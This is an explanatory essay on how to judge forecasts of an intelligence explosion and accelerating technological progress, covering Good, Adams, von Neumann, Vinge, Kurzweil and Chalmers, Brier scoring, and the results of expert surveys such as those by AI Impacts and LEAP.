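# Whom and what to believe on forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of knowledge growth

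## What these forecasts claim and what makes a forecast checkable

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and from the start forecasters predicted when it would happen. Forecasters have also made related predictions that technology, or human knowledge as a whole, will soon grow explosively. There is no past intelligence explosion to compare these forecasts with, so readers judge them by the forecaster's standing, the number of specialists who agree, a trend line, a mathematical model, a record of earlier predictions, or inside knowledge of what AI companies have built. Before weighing any of these, a reader needs to know exactly what the forecaster predicted.

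### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The rest of his argument has four steps.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
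2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than its human builders could, and so could build something better than itself.
3. The successor would be a better designer again, so the step repeats.
4. Machine intelligence would climb quickly and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left the repetition implicit. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes it explicit by describing a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Good's definition doesn't guarantee that each round gains as much as the last, and most of the dispute is about whether it would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the process to nuclear fission and argued that an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar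 size. If the average is 0.8, one improvement leads to 0.8 of another, then 0.64, and the total approaches five improvements, including the first. If the average is 1.1, the twentieth round alone brings nearly seven, and growth continues until it reaches some physical limit. The process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses that term whether the process dies out or becomes explosive.

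AI help with AI research is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for further gains, and a growing AI share of the work does not demonstrate that. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that also needs AI to improve chip production. Training a new model takes less time than building a factory, so two people who both predict "an intelligence explosion" may have very different speeds in mind.

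Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, but that does not refute his argument, which describes what would follow if such a machine existed and gives no reason to expect one by any particular year.

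### Three neighbouring claims

A date for human-level AI is therefore, at most, a date for the argument's starting point. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would "fairly probably" yield an ultraintelligent one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the view that AI far above human level might arrive a decade or more after AI that fully automates research, because ideas become harder to find or because hardware and data limit progress. Someone who holds that view can predict human-level AI by 2030 and still deny that an explosion will follow.

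A separate claim is that technology in general accelerates. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and its strong version holds that technical change follows smooth curves, which people can use to predict when future technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky observed that this conflicts with the strong version of the explosion thesis, in which progress runs at machine speed and no longer follows the old curve once machines smarter than people do the research. Anyone who extends the present trend in computer chips past that point to describe 2099 assumes that no explosion happens.

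Another claim, that knowledge doubles ever faster, concerns a stock of facts, papers or techniques, whoever produces them. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations have more ideas and better technology supports larger populations. Growth in that model keeps accelerating without any intelligent machines. So even strong evidence for explosive growth in knowledge does not by itself support Good's conclusion.

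Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "technological singularity", a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Sandberg counted nine meanings of it in the literature. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often use the word for the intelligence explosion itself, whereas *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves it for the end state and treats the explosion as the process that leads there. Few forecasters, if any, expect growth to reach infinity, though critics sometimes dismiss the whole subject on the ground that nothing real can. Ord shows that if each cycle of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large each gain is, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

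### Which stage a forecast is about

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) into three stages. The first is capability, when a system that can do the work exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workflows include it. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when it begins to measurably change productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the human authors checked and revised it, but the division is simple enough for readers to judge on its merits.

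In their example, a computer scientist predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They may both be right, and the lag between capability and economic effect could be even longer. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories first adopted it, and the same lag after a 2030 capability would put the economic effects between 2050 and 2070. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. The length of the lag is therefore a separate forecast, which can be badly wrong even when the forecast of the capability is right.

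An intelligence explosion belongs to the capability stage. It could begin inside a laboratory before it affected the wider economy, so economic statistics are a poor way to detect one early.

It is easy to assign a forecast to the wrong stage. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they treat a survey's date for the "full automation of labor" as including deployment. The survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sorting out the stages does not remove every disagreement. The RAND team found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

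### Grounds for believing a forecast

Reputation is the oldest reason to believe a forecast. It carries weight if the achievement behind it drew on the same skill as the forecast. A fair test includes the person's misses as well as hits, and compares their record with that of less famous people who had the same information. Sometimes people credit a forecaster's reputation when the argument is what persuaded them, and then readers can examine the argument without regard to who made it.

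Agreement among experts is stronger evidence the more independently they formed their views. A thousand researchers who have all absorbed the same few essays provide far less evidence than a thousand independent opinions would. Their expertise also has to cover the question. AI researchers know the field but mostly have no training in forecasting. Superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate results in earlier forecasting tournaments) are skilled at forecasting but mostly lack expertise in AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. The experts' answers also need to stay roughly the same when someone rewords the question.

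Anyone can check the past data behind a measured trend. A forecaster who extends the trend still has to show that the measured quantity tracks the thing being forecast, and that whatever drove the trend will last until the forecast date. For example, Sarma and colleagues rate growth in the computing power used to train AI among the most robust signals available. However, computing power is necessary for capability but not sufficient, and they rate specific predicted years among the least robust.

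An explicit model also includes reasons why the trend should continue, so critics can see which assumption to attack. A model is credible only if its inputs have been measured, its output doesn't depend on a single unknown number, and outsiders can reproduce it. Models that base their dates on the computing capacity of the human brain do poorly by these standards, because modest changes in the biological estimates shift the predicted date by decades.

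A scored record of past forecasts is the most direct evidence of skill. The record must include enough resolved questions to rule out luck, and the forecaster should have beaten a simple rule such as "next year will look like this year". The questions should also resemble the one at hand, which is the hardest condition to meet.

AI companies see systems and internal data that outsiders do not, but this access helps only if the internal evidence would look different if the forecast were wrong, and if insiders would report that difference. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating corporate spending as separate evidence for a forecast. The biggest investors often publish the boldest dates too, so their investments and forecasts reinforce each other without providing independent confirmation.

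### Event, deadline and rule

A checkable forecast has a stated event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will soon transform science" has none of these. "An AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025" (MMLU is a test of knowledge across 57 subjects) has an event and a deadline, and lacks only a rule about whose published result counts. Good's forecast also lacked a rule, but it didn't need one because no machine came close to what he predicted by the deadline.

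To make forecasts checkable, platforms such as Metaculus must choose concrete criteria for "general AI", and these are narrower than the idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. It is harder to write criteria for an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that it is unclear whether a model of the process should track intelligence or merely the efficiency of computation. Usable criteria would have to specify a measure of AI progress and a rate of increase, and explain how to distinguish the work of AI systems from the effect of more staff and more chips.

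The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that have resolved. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Good's "more probable than not" means a probability above 50%, and the event did not happen, so his forecast scores worse than 0.25.

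Because the error is squared, forecasters score best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Raising a forecast to sound bold, or lowering it to sound safe, increases the expected error.

Calibration is a separate virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another person, also calibrated, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest gets a better score, 0.09, because they can tell wet days from dry ones.

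Forecasts of AI usually give a single year, but different years can summarise the same belief. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to 2029, 15% to 2032, 20% to 2036, 20% to 2050 and 15% to 2100. The most likely year is 2029. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2036. The mean is about 2046 because the small chance of a very late date raises it, and if the forecaster gave any weight to "never", there would be no finite mean. A headline that this person "predicts 2029" would name a year that the forecaster thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. A median alone is hardly better for scoring, because it amounts to a forecast of roughly 50% that the event will happen by that year, which gets a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not it does. Proper scoring needs probabilities for several deadlines.

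### An event that happens at most once

All of this works by averaging over many cases, and an intelligence explosion would happen at most once. A single outcome reveals very little about the person who forecast it, because someone who gives events a 51% chance expects 49 in 100 of them not to happen. Good's miss is therefore weak evidence against him. If the explosion did happen, the forecasts would be scored too late to help anyone decide whom to believe.

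Anyone judging these forecasters can therefore score them only on nearer events, and must then argue that their skill carries over to more distant ones. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it carries over automatically. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on a vague, unprecedented change decades away.

Choosing which nearer-term events to forecast matters as much as scoring the forecasts. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2030 and someone who expects none this century should disagree about something that will be settled sooner, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do or the length of the tasks they complete unaided. If the two give the same odds on every nearer-term event, no scoring rule can show before 2030 which of them is more accurate.

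## The case for individual foresight

Readers have often judged forecasts of an intelligence explosion by who made them, because there were no accuracy scores to use instead. A visionary is someone whose forecasts people believe mainly because of reputation, achievements or force of argument. The main early forecasts of runaway progress came from a historian, a mathematician, a science fiction writer and an inventor, none of whom consulted a survey of experts.

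### Why one person might be right

An argument can be sound before any data exist. When Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, there were no self-improving machines to measure, and anyone who insisted on measurements would have had to wait until machines had begun improving themselves. Readers could still check each step of the argument, and whether the steps were sound did not depend on how many people agreed with them.

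Outsiders may also notice what a profession overlooks. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes "scientist's pessimism", the error researchers make when they become so absorbed in today's difficulties that they forget how much better their tools will be. His example is the human genome. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century or more. At that pace the job would have taken 10,000 years, but with output doubling every year it would have taken a little over 13, and the project finished in 2003. However, Kurzweil chose this example knowing the outcome, and he does not count the cases in which sceptical specialists were right.

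Surveys average what people already think, so they preserve shared errors that a lone thinker may avoid. If a thousand people estimate a date, averaging reduces the error from their independent mistakes by a factor of about 32 (the square root of a thousand), but it does not reduce an error they all make in the same direction. Kurzweil believes that specialists share such an error in assuming that the next fifty years will bring roughly as much change as the last fifty. By his account, nearly every speaker at a conference that *Time* magazine held in 2003 reasoned this way about the next half-century.

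So a lone thinker can be right while most specialists are wrong. But dissenters contradict one another, which means many of them must be mistaken. A reader can choose among them by checking their arguments, and needs to trust a dissenter only on the parts nobody can check.

### Adams and the law of acceleration

The earliest of the forecasts, in a chapter of Henry Adams's autobiography called *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), began with coal. Adams estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Some of that growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton at the end of the period as at the start, so the tonnage alone would have doubled only about every 14 or 15 years.

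Adams tried the same ratio on ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Adams halved that figure for every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough. He did not check it against a real ship's engine. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and said the period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He concluded that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

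Five years later, Adams (1909) extended the law from power to thought in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He proposed that the length of each phase in the history of thought, in years, is the square root of the previous one's length. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would then last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase would last about four years and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran for another century, the next two would last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and the limit would come in about 2025.

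Anyone can check that this argument fails, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is three centuries, and the square root of three is 1.73, so a historian who counted in centuries would have put the end of the Electric Phase in 2073 and the limit of thought in about 2205. Counting in months puts both in 1905. The date of 2025 comes from the arbitrary choice to count in years, though it may look prescient after the recent boom in AI.

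Adams also made the theory hard to disprove. He allowed that thought might stop advancing for an indefinitely long period, or that the change might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. He added that if the formula did not fit the facts, the physicist should try other values.

Adams had earned his standing by writing history, which gave readers no reason to trust his physics. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, notes that he was the "doyen" of American historians, which made his amateur science all the more disturbing when he published a related theory in 1910. The later singularity movement did not rely on his reputation either. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind forecasts of transformative AI, remark that most accounts of the movement overlook him.

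### Von Neumann's remark

Those accounts usually begin with John von Neumann, who had a far better claim to authority on machines. He created much of game theory, planned early work on electronic computers and, near the end of his life, began a theory of automata (self-operating machines, and organisms viewed as such machines). His place in those accounts rests on one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

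Ulam, a mathematician who had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years, put no quotation marks around the sentence and did not say which of them had used the phrase. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the obituary as "written in haste". Vinge later presented the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" it, and then credited him with observing that progress is exponential, although Ulam had written only that it was accelerating.

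The sentence contains no date, no mechanism and no intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that von Neumann was describing technology so advanced that the future became unknowable, whereas he himself saw the creation of something smarter than people as the fundamental cause. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its entry for *Singularity*.

In a 1955 magazine essay, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), von Neumann warned instead that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. Industry had relied since the mid-eighteenth century on having ever more territory to expand into, and the territory was running out. He did call progress in control "explosive". By control he meant the communication of information within an organism or mechanism, so he saw rapid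 change coming in the right field. But neither passage predicts an intelligence explosion.

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann also gives some evidence of how good a forecaster he was. Ulam called most of his guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought it extremely likely that another calamity would follow almost immediately, but it never came. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events, possibly because of game theory. One friend's memory is much weaker evidence than a scored record, but it suggests that von Neumann's brilliance did not guarantee accuracy about events only a few years away.

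### Vinge's three mechanisms

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, turned the singularity into a forecast about machines. In a short 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Part of his evidence was that writers, he thought, could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held back progress. He offered no mechanism. Fisher and Severini point out that he considered the outcome more certain than the process that would produce it.

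Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge described the mechanisms in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He relied first on the steady improvement of computer hardware over decades, and expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive once machines were substantially more powerful than the brain. He then adopted Good's argument and added an analogy about speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people as people outpace animals.

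Vinge's remaining mechanism is competition. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Competition explains why people would keep trying, but it doesn't show that what they are trying to build is possible. Vinge concedes this when he writes that the Singularity will happen if it can.

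Vinge was also unusually clear about dates. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The forecast specifies an event and a deadline, which is still four years away, but it includes no rule for recognising superhuman intelligence.

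Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines of the day could be as much as ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". He kept returning to this possibility. His list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, and he had earlier joined critics such as the economist Robin Hanson in a long public email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

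Journalists had other reasons for listening to Vinge. Elon University, which keeps a database of early predictions about the internet, says he was interviewed in the early 1990s because his story *True Names* had anticipated problems of identity and privacy online. *Wired* headlined its 1995 article "Singular Visionary". The story counts in his favour, because it was about computers and he wrote it before most people had used a network. But it is one success from a career spent imagining futures, and nobody had counted the failures. The NASA connection is weaker evidence, because the sponsor of a symposium does not vouch for every paper presented there.

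### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that feedback makes progress exponential. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces the methods that create the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate also rises. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and engineers then switch to another.

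Fisher and Severini call the resulting pattern a cascade of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If a steeper successor takes over each time, the series as a whole can keep growing exponentially. The law's weakness is that it depends on a new method being ready whenever an old one levels off, and past successions are the only evidence that one will be.

For computing, Kurzweil plotted data on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. By his account, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He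 expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing to keep improving.

Critics can test a graph like this without knowing anything about the man who drew it. In *Essay Review*, Hutchinson objects that Kurzweil left out analog computers, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. In the mid-twentieth century they solved complicated differential equations at about 100,000 times the speed shown on Kurzweil's curve for digital machines. Hutchinson finds the omission inconsistent, because Kurzweil expects future gains to come partly from methods that are not purely digital, such as neural networks. There is a case for leaving analog computers out, since they could not do everything digital ones could, but the shape of the curve then depends partly on a decision about what counts as a computer.

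The larger claims are harder to test because nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress, while the price and speed of a computer are easy to look up. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, while a rate that rises continuously gives about 15,000. This discrepancy is minor compared with the lack of a way to measure progress.

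*The Six Epochs* extends the law back to the Big Bang. Its epochs are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final stage in which intelligence spreads through the universe. One graph plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had chosen convenient milestones, so he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. This makes his personal taste an unlikely explanation, but the compilers may all share a preference for recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose analysis of the lists Kurzweil used, has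 also disputed that the growth will continue.

His dates come from the computing trend plus an assumption about brain research. He expected supercomputers to have the processing power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Brain scanning would yield working software models of intelligence by the mid-2020s. A computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of that decade (usually quoted as 2029), and the Singularity would follow in the mid-2040s (usually quoted as 2045). By his reasoning, the 2029 date requires neuroscientists to work out how the brain operates as well as faster chips, and the 49 machines are no evidence about the neuroscience.

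Kurzweil's reputation comes from work close to his subject. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Frank Rosenblatt invited the teenage Kurzweil to work on his pioneering neural network. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, became his mentor at MIT. Kurzweil later won honours as an inventor and a post at Google, where his title, according to Fisher and Severini, is "AI Visionary".

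He has also appealed to his own record. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, he says that he began studying trends to help with his inventions, and that the "road map" of the 1990s and early 2000s in his first book "worked out quite well". A track record is the right kind of evidence for trusting a forecaster, provided that someone else scores it. An inventor has to judge when components will be cheap enough for a product, and that skill plausibly carries over to forecasting computer prices five or ten years ahead, but it has no obvious bearing on forecasts about the fate of the universe.

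### Prophecy in scientific dress

Many critics call Kurzweil's theory a religion because of that last step, from computer prices to the cosmos. They can cite his own claims that after the Singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands" and that the universe's "ultimate destiny" is to be saturated with intelligence. Fisher and Severini report that in a documentary he answered the question of whether God exists with "Not yet".

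The critics include scholars of religion. Tirosh-Samuelson, in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, describes the wider movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology as a secularist faith. In the same collection, Ronald Cole-Turner compares the Singularity with the Rapture, when, in some popular Christian teaching, God will carry believers up to heaven. In a news article, *Promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), a critic named Lindvall prefers to compare it with Gnosticism, an ancient movement whose followers, as he describes them, hoped to save themselves by being smart. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, suggests in the same article that the Singularity offers scientific, non-religious people the comfort that heaven offers believers.

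Kelly's remark explains why someone might want the forecast to be true. Comforting beliefs can still be true, so the remark is a reason to check the evidence more carefully and to give less weight to the testimony of people who hope to live forever. It applies less well to Vinge, who thought human extinction was one possible outcome and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if the event were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

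The charge is stronger against the claim of inevitability. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who believe technology is bound to transform humanity from people who consider it likely under stated conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is in the second group, and his conditions are that present trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. If either condition fails, his forecast no longer holds, whereas someone who believes that the universe has a destiny can treat any setback as a delay.

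In an email to the article's reporter, Kurzweil called the comparison "incorrect" because religions arose in pre-scientific times and rest on faith. This assumes that his own view rests on science, which is the point in dispute. A better defence is that he publishes graphs that a critic like Hutchinson can attack with data, and that he answers opponents at length. In Edge's *One Half of an Argument*, for example, he accuses the computer scientist Jaron Lanier of mischaracterising many of the views Lanier attacks. That defence covers the history of computing, but no comparable data support a claim that intelligence will saturate the universe.

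### Chalmers's premises

The most effective answer came from Chalmers, a philosopher who made no claim to foresight. In 2010 he restated Good's argument as three premises so that readers could dispute them one at a time.

1. There will be AI, meaning machine intelligence of human level, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which exceeds human level.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which exceeds human level by far.

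It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades or years. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013) gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples.

People who think intelligence requires a biological brain will reject premise 1. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers argues that they will probably use a method they can improve, such as a learning program that does better with more computing power, and that improving the method will then yield AI+. Premise 3 requires the strongest assumption, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. People who expect diminishing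 returns will reject it.

Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, complained after an early talk that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published version defines them by comparison with human intelligence, but it can't supply an agreed scale for how far one system exceeds another. The condition about defeaters can also be abused. If anything that prevents AI++ counts as a defeater, the conclusion is little more than the tautology that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it. The argument has content only to the extent that its defenders limit what counts as a defeater.

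Still, the argument gave critics something definite to criticize. Chalmers (2012) replied to a symposium of 26 contributions, many of which addressed it in detail. Other defenders discarded even more of Kurzweil's assumptions. Muehlhauser (2012) does not assume that Moore's law will continue, that progress is exponential, or that better hardware determines progress in software. Because each extra step in a predicted sequence of events makes the whole sequence less probable, he looks for outcomes that many different routes would reach, much as eyes evolved many times along separate paths.

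Readers can accept Chalmers's argument without trusting him, but it doesn't show when to expect AI++. Prinz takes the time frame "within centuries" to mean that nobody now alive will see AI++. That doesn't follow, because the phrase sets only an outer limit and is compatible with both 2030 and 2300. Vinge's range and Kurzweil's years depend on trends that Chalmers's premises leave out, so a reader who wants a date has to judge those trends separately.

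## The case for asking many experts

Another way to estimate a date is to ask the people who build AI systems. In expert elicitation, researchers put a fixed set of questions to specialists and combine the answers. Fisher and Severini recount that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and instead used surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century.

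### Why specialists might know

Specialists know where effort has led to progress and where it hasn't. They can't foresee particular breakthroughs, but they may not need to in order to forecast overall progress. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, point out that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been steady over long periods, although nobody could predict the individual discoveries. Progress in AI performance in games and computer vision was similarly regular, and researchers who had watched it could use that regularity in their forecasts.

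Combining specialists' answers also cancels some of their independent mistakes, but not the ones they share. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research on prediction markets and elections in which the combined forecast beat most individual forecasts.

Other researchers can inspect a survey and repeat it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey that had a preregistered analysis plan and reused most of its questions from 2016. Vinge's 1993 judgement was one person's, so nobody can repeat it with a new sample.

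However, it is unclear how much specialist knowledge goes into the answers. If knowledge of the technical obstacles shaped forecasts, senior researchers should give different dates from newcomers. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted the date a researcher gave, but the region where the researcher had been an undergraduate did. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, although the technical obstacles are the same on both continents.

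### From three answers to one curve

A full forecast of when an event will happen is a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each date. In the surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, each respondent supplies three points on that curve. Half receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each.

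The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with one adjustable number for the shape and another for the time scale. A computer chooses the two numbers that bring the curve closest to the three points. Finally, the analysts average the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the event within *t* years, the group's curve is

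*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which it passes 50%.

That year can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think success by then is unlikely. The method also handles "never" answers poorly, because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually. The analysts replaced "never" with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

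### What the surveys found

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller used a simpler method in their survey of 2012 and 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and took the median of the answers. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 (31%) replied. The median answer was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean for a 50% chance was 2081, because a few people chose very late years. The medians and the mean exclude people who answered "never", as a sixth of respondents did for the 90% chance.

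In 2016, Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that gave almost the same date, 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents also answered again, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant in such a small group.

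By 2023 the team was writing to authors from six conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%). The three waves used the same definitions, so their results are comparable. The last column gives the date for the full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
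|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The journal version of the 2023 results came out in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called that survey the most recent large one. Anyone who now cites 2047 as the experts' date is citing opinions from October 2023.

HLMI would only be the starting point of an intelligence explosion, so the team asked about the explosion separately. They presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Asked about machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that they would exist within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.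 These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. They may be stable because opinion is settled, but people with no opinion would also choose "about even".

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to avoid some weaknesses of one-off surveys. The institute questions the same people about once a month, gives them written rules for deciding each outcome, and awards prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues heard from 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For comparison, they questioned 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, whereas the 2016 survey took 12 minutes.

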